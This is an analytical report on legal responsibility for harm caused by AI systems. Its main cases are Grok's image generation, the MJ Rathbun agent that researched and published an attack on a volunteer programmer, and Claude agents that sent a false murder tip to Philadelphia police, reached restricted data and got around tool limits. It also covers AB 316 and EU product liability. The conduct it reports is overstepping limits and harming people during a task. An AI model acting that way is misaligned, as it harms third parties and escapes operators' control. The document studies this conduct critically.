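Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In February it announced that its researchers would audit X and Grok using accounts and devices managed by Ofcom, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that on 14 October it narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that accounts without age checks could access some pornography on X, and X had fixed this. Ofcom made no finding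 on whether X had broken its duties to children. It promised another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom also faced a gap in the Online Safety Act, which covers what users share with each other and what they find through search. If Grok posts a picture of a woman on X, Ofcom can ask whether X did enough to prevent it. If the separate Grok service makes the same picture for one user in private, Ofcom says it can't investigate how the image was created, even if it is illegal. The most it can do is require age checks if the service produces pornography. Britain's data protection regulator opened its own investigation on 3 February, which may fill some of the gap because it covers how xAI developed Grok as well as how the companies used it.

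The European case is about what X did before it launched the tool. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large platforms, X must assess the risks its service creates. It must also send regulators a separate assessment before adding a feature that critically changes those risks. The European Commission is investigating whether X did this for Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X could be in breach of these duties regardless of who typed the requests.

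Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item" and that none mentioned Grok. AI Forensics notes that X's reporting did name generative AI in general as a serious source of risk.

An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December. Vergnolle doubts that adding new rules is better than enforcing existing ones. The Grok case somewhat supports her view, because the Commission had been investigating it for ten months without announcing a result.

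California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January and gave it five days to describe what it was doing. He demanded that the company stop creating sexually explicit images of people without their consent and stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" the creation of such images (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Bonta didn't have to decide whether xAI made the images or was an accomplice of the users who did, because the demand covers both.

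Virginia and Oregon avoid that question in another way, by suing Musk's companies under consumer protection laws. Virginia argues that the companies misrepresented their safeguards, which they could have done no matter who typed the prompts. But these laws protect consumers, and a woman in one of the pictures may never have used X. Vergnolle also cites a complaint by private plaintiffs that xAI left out "industry-standard guardrails", as well as accusations that it trained Grok on child abuse material, but these remain allegations.

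Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as one violation. It also wants the companies to give up any "ill-gotten gains", which might include subscription fees from people who paid to keep using the image tool after 9 January.

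## AI agents that acted unasked: an attack on a volunteer and a false police tip, 2026

Grok's users had asked for the pictures they got, but in two cases from 2026 an AI agent did something harmful that, as far as anyone can tell, nobody had asked for. In February, an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. In July, an agent run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic disclosed the false tip under its own name. The person who ran MJ Rathbun has come forward but remains anonymous.

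### "You respond, dont ask me"

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Anyone can propose a change, and the maintainers decide whether to accept it. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed one, and Shambaugh closed the proposal. The agent then researched him and published a blog post of about 1,100 words. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

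The operator later explained the set-up in an anonymous account that Shambaugh quotes at length. It was "a kind of social experiment" to see if an agent could find and fix bugs in scientific software. It worked like this:

- The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act through a computer's programs and online accounts.
- It had its own accounts and its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that kept it away from the operator's personal data.
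- The operator switched it between several models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did.
- On the operator's instructions, it set itself timed reminders to look for projects, write fixes, propose them and answer comments.
- It kept a public blog about its work.
- A text file called SOUL.md described its personality, and the agent could edit this file.

The operator had therefore considered the risk the agent posed to them, but other people's only safeguard was a few lines in the personality file.

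Most of the operator's messages were five to ten words long, such as "what code did you fix?" When the agent reported that someone had commented on its work, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". With that reply, the operator told the agent to stop bringing other people's comments to a human, something many of the makers in earlier cases would have needed their software to do.

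Shambaugh's earlier post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, reconstructs the agent's activity from public records on GitHub, the site where programmers share and discuss code. A reader, Robert Lehmann, had shown Shambaugh how to do this.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10 February, evening | The agent begins 59 hours of continuous activity, during which it proposes the change to matplotlib |
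| About eight hours in | It publishes the attack |
| Later in the same stretch | It publishes an apology, but the attack stays online |
| Friday 13 February, morning | The stretch ends |
| The following days | It goes on proposing code to other projects and blogging |
| Six days after the attack | The operator comes forward |

### Three explanations and their odds

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the sentences around it suggest that the operator left out a "not". Shambaugh treats the account as uncertain and gives three possible explanations, with a probability for each.

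| Explanation | Shambaugh's odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | It worked day and night and produced long posts faster than a person could. Its style differs from the operator's. It apologised and attacked nobody else. |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved | 20% | Nobody can verify the operator's account or the personality file. The operator could send messages throughout, and waited six days to come forward. |
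| A person wrote it and pretended to be an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before. One study estimated that 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, came from people posing as bots. |

The evidence includes differences in style. The operator's post is rambling and has spelling mistakes, while the agent's posts have the headers, bold type and dashes common in AI writing. The operator's apostrophes are curly, as if pasted from a word processor, and the agent's are straight.

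This evidence counts heavily against the third explanation but does little to separate the first two, because an agent told to "hit back at him" would also write quickly, work all night and use straight apostrophes. Without the third explanation, Shambaugh's figures become 79 per cent for an undirected attack and 21 per cent for a directed one. The higher figure for an undirected attack has to rest on the apology, the lack of an obvious motive and the operator's own word.

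The operator's account is somewhat credible, because "you respond, dont ask me" is an embarrassing thing to admit. The message logs would make it more credible. Shambaugh thinks opportunists were probably behind the cryptocurrency named after the agent, which launched an hour or two after the story took off on the forum Hacker News. The timing supports him, since someone who had planned the attack to promote a coin would have had it ready.

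One of Shambaugh's readers, Évelyne, doubted that the attack was autonomous because it was too different from the rest of the agent's blog. She suggested that the operator was playing a character, took the rejection personally and used the agent to retaliate. Some of this fits Shambaugh's second explanation, and outsiders cannot rule it out. Odds of four to one seem a little high on the public record alone, but the order of the three explanations is probably right.

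Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy hardly matters to anyone but safety researchers, because personal attacks are now easy to carry out either way. That is true for potential targets, but the degree of autonomy matters a good deal for blame, since a person who orders an attack on a stranger has done something much worse than a person who fails to supervise a program.

### Who wrote "Don't stand down"?

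Even if the agent acted without direction, its personality file may explain why it was combative. The file is about 290 words long and begins with a line that describes the agent as a "scientific programming God". The instructions are to have strong opinions, call things out and not "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". The file also includes the phrase "Charm over cruelty" and a rule against being "an asshole", followed by "Everything else is fair game."

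Shambaugh's 75 per cent covers two accounts of how the file was written, and he doesn't give a separate figure for each. In the first, the operator wrote it more or less as published, which would explain mistakes that a language model rarely makes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" In the second, the agent gradually rewrote the file itself. OpenClaw's standard version of the file includes an instruction for agents to update it, many of the lines read like AI prose, and the agent could have picked things up during its time on Moltbook. Shambaugh suspects a mixture of the two.

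The operator claimed not to know when two of the lines, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", appeared or changed. The second includes an instruction to support the "1st ammendment", and that misspelling makes it one of the lines most likely to be the operator's own.

If the operator wrote the combative lines, this kind of attack was foreseeable. MJ Rathbun's file did not mention attacking people who reject the agent's code. But an operator who had followed xAI's explanation of Grok's posts seven months earlier would have known that a model can take a swaggering instruction much further than its writer meant.

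If the agent added the lines, the operator still chose to run a program that rewrites its own instructions. Miller and colleagues argued after Tay that anyone who releases software that changes itself should expect surprises and prepare for them. Preparing would have been easy here, because the file takes little more than a minute to read and included an instruction to tell the user about any changes. The operator either learned about the new lines and left them in, or never checked the file.

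The operator deserves more blame if they wrote the bad files than if the agent drifted by editing its own, but in both versions the operator had the same duty to watch the agent, explain what happened and stop it. The remedies differ more. Operators who write bad files need better advice. If agents drift by editing their own files, the software should require a person to approve each edit, and the makers of OpenClaw share responsibility for a default that encourages such edits.

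Shambaugh thinks the file is remarkable mostly for being so ordinary. He quotes the blogger Theahura, who called it "a very tame configuration" that caused real harm anyway. This makes the operator a little less blameworthy, because few people would read those 290 words and predict a researched personal attack. But nobody has reported how often such a file leads to one. Someone could test this by running agents with the published file on each of the main models, rejecting their code a few hundred times and counting the attacks. If one rejection in ten led to an attack, the operator was running something plainly dangerous, but if it was one in 10,000, the operator was mostly unlucky. Even at that lower rate, with thousands of people running similar agents, one of those agents was going to attack someone.

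One company's model presumably wrote the attack, and that company would want to know why its training had not prevented it. Outsiders can't tell which company to ask because the operator kept switching models.

### Six more days

Reading the attack before it was published would have taken the operator about five minutes. The operator had set up the blog to follow what the agent was doing without getting messages from it, and so already planned to read the posts. A private blog would have provided the same information, but this one was public, and the operator read the attack after everyone else could.

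Curtis, a reader who was promoting a more cautious system, pointed out that with an approval step the attack would have remained a draft until someone reviewed it. The operator would have lost some of the fun but little of the science, because the experiment was about whether an agent could fix software, and the agent could have kept proposing fixes while its essays waited for approval. Another reader, Nenad N, who was also building a rival, noted that the agent's only safety measure was the personality file. Even if such a file includes an instruction not to be cruel, the program can still publish a cruel essay.

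The operator's conduct after the attack is harder to excuse than anything before it. When the agent sent messages about the bad reaction on GitHub, the operator answered, "you should act more professional", and by their own account gave no other response. The agent ran for six days after publishing the attack, and the operator has not explained why. Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it.

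Years earlier, makers of Twitter bots had told each other to watch their bots and fix or remove any that went wrong. Jeffry van der Goot deleted his bot the day the police called, and Microsoft switched Tay off within a day, although it had invested a good deal of money and pride in it. Nobody depended on MJ Rathbun, so its operator could have paused it and lost only the chance to see what happened next.

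The agent posted a comment arguing that its operator was not simply responsible. It claimed that a boss who says "don't do that again" after the event bears less responsibility than one who "preaches restraint beforehand", which is backwards. It also asked what an operator can do to an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note", although the operator could delete the agent and soon did. Shambaugh warns against reading much into the comment, which also said that the agent had deployed itself. The comment is best treated as more unpredictable output, like the apology posted by the Grok account.

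The agent's own apology had the same defect, because the attack stayed online afterward. Removing it was the one repair that would have helped Shambaugh. He called the operator's later apology half-hearted, but the operator also published the personality file and described the set-up, which is more than Microsoft did for Tay.

### Finding the person behind an agent

For six days Shambaugh had nobody to complain to. He contrasts this with the case of a reporter at the news site Ars Technica who used AI while covering his story and published quotations that Shambaugh had never said. The site admitted this, the reporter apologised, and the more than 1,300 people who commented on the site's statement knew who was responsible.

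Shambaugh calls MJ Rathbun "untraceable", but a court might be able to trace the operator even though a private person could not. GitHub hosted the accounts, several companies supplied the models and another probably rented out the server. Each is likely to have an email address or a payment record, which a judge might be able to order it to hand over. But Shambaugh would have had to sue an unknown person, and the lawsuit would probably have cost much more than the operator had paid to run the agent. An operator who ran a freely downloadable model on a home computer would leave fewer records.

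While the operator was still silent, Shambaugh suggested a way to prove control of the agent without giving a name:

1. The operator makes up a random key and sends it to Shambaugh in a private message.
2. The operator then posts the same key from one of the agent's accounts.
3. Only someone who controls that account could do both, so the message must come from the operator or an accomplice.

This would stop impostors from claiming the agent, and the operator did eventually show control by posting on the agent's blog. But such proof can't establish whether the operator's story is true, and it gives the injured person nobody to hold to that story.

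Shambaugh wants rules on identifying AI agents, tracing their owners and making operators liable, and he wants platforms to have a duty to enforce them. A platform could verify who runs each automated account and keep the name private unless a court or a serious complaint required disclosure. Twitter's application form for bot makers left a roughly similar record. Publicly naming every agent's operator would be simpler, but it seems excessive because it could start witch hunts. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and background in his own case but kept them to himself to avoid one.

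Such a record would not have prevented the attack, and a determined harasser would lie on the form or pretend to be human. But this operator seems to have been more careless than malicious, and might have given the agent fuller instructions than "you should act more professional" if GitHub had known whom to contact.

Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the agent's profile now carried a statement that it would "cease all activity indefinitely" and that the operator had deleted its virtual machine and server. Shambaugh had asked for the shutdown, but he had also asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record, and had earlier said that people needed to see the history of the personality file. Unless the operator kept copies, the deletion probably destroyed that history and the message logs, which were much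 of the evidence. The operator could have stopped the harm just as well by switching the agent off and saving its files.

### "I may have information regarding this case"

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It describes four kinds of action that Claude took on real websites and systems during tests and the company's own work. Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms that it should not have, reached data behind a restriction, and got around a limit on one of its own tools.

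According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, it reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders and filled in the form with a false tip. It said it might have information and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch.

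Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, open or use accounts, give out personal details or "submit anything destructive". The company admits that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". They were a blocklist of actions instead of words, and like other blocklists they failed on a harm their writers hadn't thought of, in this case a false witness statement. Claude had to work out for itself whether a fake murder tip was destructive, though a thoughtful person might well have decided that it was.

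A rule that Claude could fill in forms but never send them would have covered police tips, visa applications and other forms nobody had thought of. The company could also have enforced it in the software by blocking all submissions, regardless of the model's output. Random selection made such a rule more necessary, because an agent sent to enough random pages will reach some where a false entry matters, much as Bitnik's random shopper was likely to buy drugs eventually. Even if only one page in 1,000 is of this kind, 10,000 pages will include about ten.

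A clearer instruction doesn't always work, however. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions a separate incident in which Claude submitted forms to a government website "instead of stopping before submission". This may be the visa form incident that Stan (2026) mentions in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*. Claude apparently went past the point where it was meant to stop when submitting the forms, whereas no one had set such a point for the murder tip.

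Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't finish a task as given. The word fits the cases of the restricted data and the tool limit. It doesn't fit the tip very well, because Claude was acting on instructions that had a gap, not working around a restriction. "Persistence" also makes the problem sound like a trait of Claude's, although people at Anthropic wrote those instructions.

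The company seems to accept much of this. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean developers' forum's summary of the report, says Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating clearly which targets and actions were allowed. Anthropic also says that people give agents vague tasks every day, so it relies on training and on classifiers, programs that check what a model is doing, as well. That is a fair point, because the detailed cases came, according to the summary, from web searches, filling in forms and other ordinary work that customers give agents, and few customers will write better instructions than Anthropic's own staff.

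### Eighty-one days

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. It told the police on 7 October and published its report two days later. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though the delay was 81 days, closer to three months.

The 72 days in which nobody noticed the tip are the more serious failure. Anthropic evidently kept a record of what Claude had written, since it could quote the tip. Reading every step that test agents take would be a huge job, but a daily list of the forms they submitted would be much shorter, and "unsolved murders" would have stood out on it. The nine days are easier to understand, because the company was checking other cases and had several agencies to notify, though it could have phoned Philadelphia without waiting for the rest.

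Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". This is true of the tip, but mainly because the police site's spam filter, which Anthropic had nothing to do with, kept it from reaching a detective. The police haven't said why it was filtered. If it had got through, investigators might have wasted time looking for a witness who didn't exist, or taken a false sighting as support for suspecting a real person. Outsiders can't check the claim for most of the other cases because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but withholding the names leaves Anthropic as the main judge of how much harm it did.

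The police also said that technology companies "must take all appropriate steps necessary" to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, and reminded the company that these cases involve grieving families. Amy Rosenberg (2026) reports in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that police officials met Anthropic's representatives.

Anthropic's main response was to turn off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring work (also reported in Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This makes it harder to test an agent that will work on the web. Anthropic also said it was changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely.

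In July, before it found the tip, Anthropic had disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in connection with cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company then paused some training, as well as cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Those pauses would not have covered the test that led to the tip, because Haiku 4.5 was already on the market and was doing ordinary web tasks. Anthropic found the tip four weeks after announcing the changes, and only then cut off internet access for every evaluation.

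### A person without a name and a company with one

| | MJ Rathbun's operator | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Part in the system | Ran it, using other people's software and models | Built the model, wrote the instructions and ran it |
| Learned of the harm | Apparently soon, from the agent's own messages | After 72 days |
| Then | Let the agent run on, for six days in all after the attack | Told the police after nine days, and announced the internet cut-off two days later |
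| Could change | The personality file, the schedule, the accounts | All of that, and the model's training |
| Evidence | Published the file, then deleted the machines | Kept records and quoted from them |
| Injured party's options | Write to the agent's accounts and hope | Call a meeting, demand changes, criticise the company by name |

Anthropic had far more power to prevent its agent's mistake, so more can be expected of it. It could retrain the model, write a better rule, block submissions in the software or search the logs, and it had the staff to do all four. MJ Rathbun's operator could not retrain anything. Unlike Anthropic in July, though, the operator knew promptly that the agent had hurt someone, and did almost nothing about it.

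Being a named company didn't help Anthropic notice the tip sooner, but it did affect the response once Anthropic knew, because a company that sells AI agents to businesses and governments can't easily disown one. Some of Anthropic's openness may also have been compulsory. It briefed the White House on the cases involving government agencies, and Stan reports that the White House now requires disclosure. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about its planned report when it notified them, which gave the department two days to find the tip in its records and prepare a statement before the news came out.

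Shambaugh received no notice, but he was lucky that he already knew how OpenClaw agents worked and recognised that the author was a program, not an obsessive who might come looking for him. He also had time to write a detailed reply the same day. He thinks the reply has protected his reputation so far, but that "the next thousand people won't be ready".

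## Air Canada's chatbot, California's AB 316 and the argument that nobody is responsible

Air Canada had to defend its chatbot before a tribunal, which neither MJ Rathbun's operator nor Anthropic has had to do for an agent. The dispute was over a few hundred dollars, but Californian legislators cited it when they banned the excuse that an AI acted by itself in causing harm. That excuse resembles an argument from 2004 that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible.

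### The chatbot's advice on bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The reply also linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no discount to customers who asked after the trip.

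Moffatt booked a flight each way at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November, the day before the flight home. The claim for that flight may therefore have met even the stricter rule, though the tribunal didn't discuss this. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay.

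Moffatt took the claim to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia without a lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. According to the decision, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt had to prove five things to show negligent misrepresentation:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care. It did, because Moffatt was its customer.
2. The information was wrong or misleading. The airline's own page contradicted it.
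3. The airline had been careless. The tribunal found that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the information. A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is more reliable than another.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

The third finding has the least evidence behind it, because Air Canada disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked or how anyone had tested it. It was fair to hold that silence against the company, which had all the evidence. But the decision is little help to another company that wants to know how much testing is enough.

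The chatbot's output may not have been unpredictable. ChatGPT wasn't available to the public until 30 November 2022, so Air Canada was probably using an older kind of chatbot, many of which gave replies that staff had written in advance. If so, a person wrote the wrong advice, and the case is more like an error in a printed brochure than like Tay.

The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. It made two arithmetic errors. Moffatt's two tickets cost $1,640.36, not $1,630.36, and the outbound flight at the reduced fare would have cost $464.23, not $474.23. By the tribunal's own method, Moffatt should have received another $20.

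### What the airline really argued

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". Many reports present his wording as the airline's own claim.

By his account, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but gave no reason. This is arguably worse than the famous argument, because it would also excuse the airline for anything its human staff told customers.

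Rivers replied that a chatbot is "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the company is responsible for everything on the site, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. That reasoning is sound for a customer who needs a fare rule, but it doesn't help much with an agent that publishes on its own blog or fills in forms on other people's sites.

### A law against one excuse

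The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it became a standard example. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, uses it to show that someone had tried the autonomy defence, the argument that the people behind a machine aren't liable because it acted by itself. The committee relied on a BBC report that attributed Rivers's words to the airline. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with this defence.

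The resulting law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that a plaintiff says caused harm from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". It defines AI as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate output. A language model fits that definition, but Fowler's T-shirt script probably doesn't, since it inferred nothing.

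The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which is right, because the law lets defendants keep every other defence. They may still present evidence about:

- **Causation:** whether anything they did or failed to do led to the harm.
- **Foreseeability:** whether a reasonable person would have expected harm of that kind.
- **Comparative fault:** how much of the blame belongs to someone else.

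The California Assembly's final analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), describes a hypothetical company, XYZ, that sells navigation software for driverless cars and skips some recommended safety tests to save money. One of the cars reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and injures a pedestrian. Without AB 316, XYZ might argue that the car's "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause that broke the link between the skipped tests and the injury.

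AB 316 removes that argument. The pedestrian still has to prove that XYZ was careless and that better testing would have made a difference. XYZ can still argue that the car's manufacturer should have fitted a manual override. If XYZ had run every sensible test and the car had failed in a situation no tester would have imagined, XYZ could use that as a defense and might win.

According to the Assembly's analysis, the autonomy defence "has not been legally tested", and companies sued over AI had used other defences, such as freedom of speech. AB 316 therefore bans a defence that hardly anyone was using. Its supporters wanted to act early because they expected companies to try it. The Children's Advocacy Institute, a co-sponsor, said courts had taken 25 years to decide that Amazon's marketplace was subject to the same product liability laws as a corner shop.

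### The business groups' objection

TechNet, which represents technology executives, and the California Chamber of Commerce wrote that they understood the bill's purpose but feared courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. TechNet also warned of strict liability, which means having to pay for harm without being at fault.

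The Senate committee replied that the bill only stopped defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm on its own. Plaintiffs would still have to prove every part of their case, and defendants could still rebut it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) had already rejected the point about strict liability. It said the bill did not change the basis for liability and removed "a theoretical defense" that was unlikely to work.

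The committees described their intention correctly, but the bill didn't yet contain any such assurance. The business groups largely got what they asked for. CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, shows that on 2 September 2025 the Senate added the clause on causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, the same three subjects listed in the groups' letter. The Senate then passed the amended bill by 38 votes to none, and the Assembly accepted the changes by 78 to none.

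The amendment left a puzzle. According to the Assembly's final analysis, the law is meant to rule out the argument that an AI system "acted unforeseeably", yet the new clause explicitly allows evidence about foreseeability. A court would have to separate two statements that sound alike:

- "The agent decided to attack him by itself." AB 316 bars this as a defence.
- "No reasonable person would have expected this agent to attack anyone." AB 316 allows it.

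Any competent lawyer will turn the first statement into the second. This still helps the plaintiff, because the second statement is about what the defendant could have known, and the plaintiff can answer it with test results, earlier complaints or the instructions the defendant wrote. The plaintiff can say little in reply to the first statement because it directs attention to the machine.

No court appears to have published a ruling applying AB 316 by early December 2026. In a legal newspaper that February, Zaharoff (2026) expected the courts to determine how far California's new AI laws reach. That will take time, since the median California appeal alone lasts about a year and a half.

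### MJ Rathbun's operator in a California court

Suppose Scott Shambaugh sued the operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun for libel under California law. The AI Incident Database's *Scott Shambaugh* page records that the agent's post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping" and contained claims he disputed.

| What the court would ask | What the known facts suggest | What AB 316 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Does AB 316 apply? | Yes. The operator used an AI agent, and perhaps modified it through the personality file. | – |
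| Did the post state false facts about Shambaugh? | "Gatekeeping" is mostly an opinion, but some of the disputed claims may be factual. | Nothing |
| Did the operator publish it? | The operator gave the agent a public blog and let it post without approval, but denies ordering or reading the attack. | The operator can't answer that the agent did it by itself. |
| Was the operator at fault? | The file was combative, and the operator had told the agent to respond without asking. | Nothing. The operator can still argue that nobody would have foreseen an attack. |
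| Was anyone else at fault? | Perhaps the makers of OpenClaw, or whichever company supplied the model. | The operator can still blame them, but they can't blame the agent's autonomy either. |

AB 316 therefore helps Shambaugh with one of the four questions. The case would probably depend on another, whether the operator was at fault. In American libel law, a private person usually has to show at least negligence, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it. Shambaugh is a volunteer programmer, so a court would probably treat him as private, though the operator might argue that Shambaugh had joined a public controversy about AI-written code.

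If negligence is enough, Shambaugh has a good case, because five minutes' reading before publication would have prevented the attack. If he has to show actual malice, the operator benefits from having been careless, because someone who never read the post can hardly have known that it was false. The Assembly's privacy committee noticed this problem and asked how claims that require intent, such as defamation, apply when the source is an AI system, but it left the question for later.

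The operator's position is weaker for the days after publication, because by then the operator had read the post and left it up. In the California case *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), an appeal court held that a jury could find a tavern's owners liable for an insult about a woman on the men's room wall, because the bartender had not removed it after her husband complained. A blog post is easier to remove than writing on a wall. The operator could no longer say that nobody had read the claims, but Shambaugh would still have to show the required fault about their truth.

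None of this matters until Shambaugh knows whom to sue, and AB 316 doesn't require anyone to identify themselves.

### A false accusation with a warning attached

A company can also win a case of this kind without mentioning autonomy. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT produced a false claim that someone had accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

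Tedone (2026) explains in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that the judge gave three reasons, each enough to defeat the claim. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI warned users repeatedly that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and ChatGPT had replied that it couldn't open the link to the lawsuit. Goldman adds in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl, who never published the accusation, sat on the foundation's board and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

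The second reason was that Walters hadn't shown fault, whether negligence or actual malice. Gibson Dunn, the firm that represented OpenAI, says OpenAI wasn't negligent because it leads the industry in reducing such errors and tries hard to warn users about them. Leading the industry is a weak test of care if every company in it sells a product that produces false accusations of crime. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person wouldn't release such a system at all, but the judge objected that this would put OpenAI at fault simply for operating ChatGPT.

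The third reason was that Walters couldn't recover damages. This is the least surprising, since the only person known to have read the accusation didn't believe it.

The warnings worked for OpenAI because Riehl, the only reader, had seen them. They would have helped much less if he had passed the accusation on to Walters's employer, who had seen none. They also wouldn't help much with a Grok reply on X or a post on an agent's blog, since most readers there have never agreed to any terms. Someone in Walters's position can't protect himself by reading a disclaimer, however clear.

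Air Canada was still liable even though its chatbot linked to the correct page, because the chatbot presented the link as further information and not as a warning. A notice telling customers to trust only the linked page might have helped the airline, but it would also have left them little reason to use the chatbot.

If Walters had sued in California after AB 316 took effect, he would probably still have lost. OpenAI didn't need to argue that ChatGPT had acted by itself, and AB 316 doesn't bar any of the judge's three reasons for ruling against him.

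### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union has gone further than California for some kinds of harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, which includes AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which didn't make clear whether software counted as a product.

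An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if it refuses. A company that told a European court as little about its product as Air Canada told the tribunal would risk that presumption.

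Under the directive, courts judging whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm it causes.

Manufacturers keep one defence of this kind, although individual countries can remove it. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Proving this is much harder than proving that the company's own staff didn't anticipate the defect.

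But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for work. Few of the harms in the earlier cases qualify.

| Harm | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A health chatbot gives wrong advice about a dose, and a patient is injured | Yes, if the chatbot was defective |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, on the same condition |
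| A chatbot's wrong advice costs a passenger the price of a discount | No, this is only a financial loss |
| An agent publishes an attack on a programmer | No, unless it causes a recognised psychological illness |
| An agent sends the police a false tip that wastes their time | No |

The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A hobbyist who gives away an open-source bot is therefore exempt, whatever the bot does, though other national laws may still apply.

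### Matthias's argument, premise by premise

California and the EU both assume that somebody should usually answer for what a machine does. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that this assumption is becoming unjust. His argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for a result only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
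2. Someone has that control over an ordinary machine. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
3. A machine that learns during use changes its own rules. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what it does in a particular case.
4. People often can't supervise such a machine, because it is too fast, has more information than they do or would cost too much to watch.
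5. Society won't give these machines up, because simpler programs can't do the same jobs.
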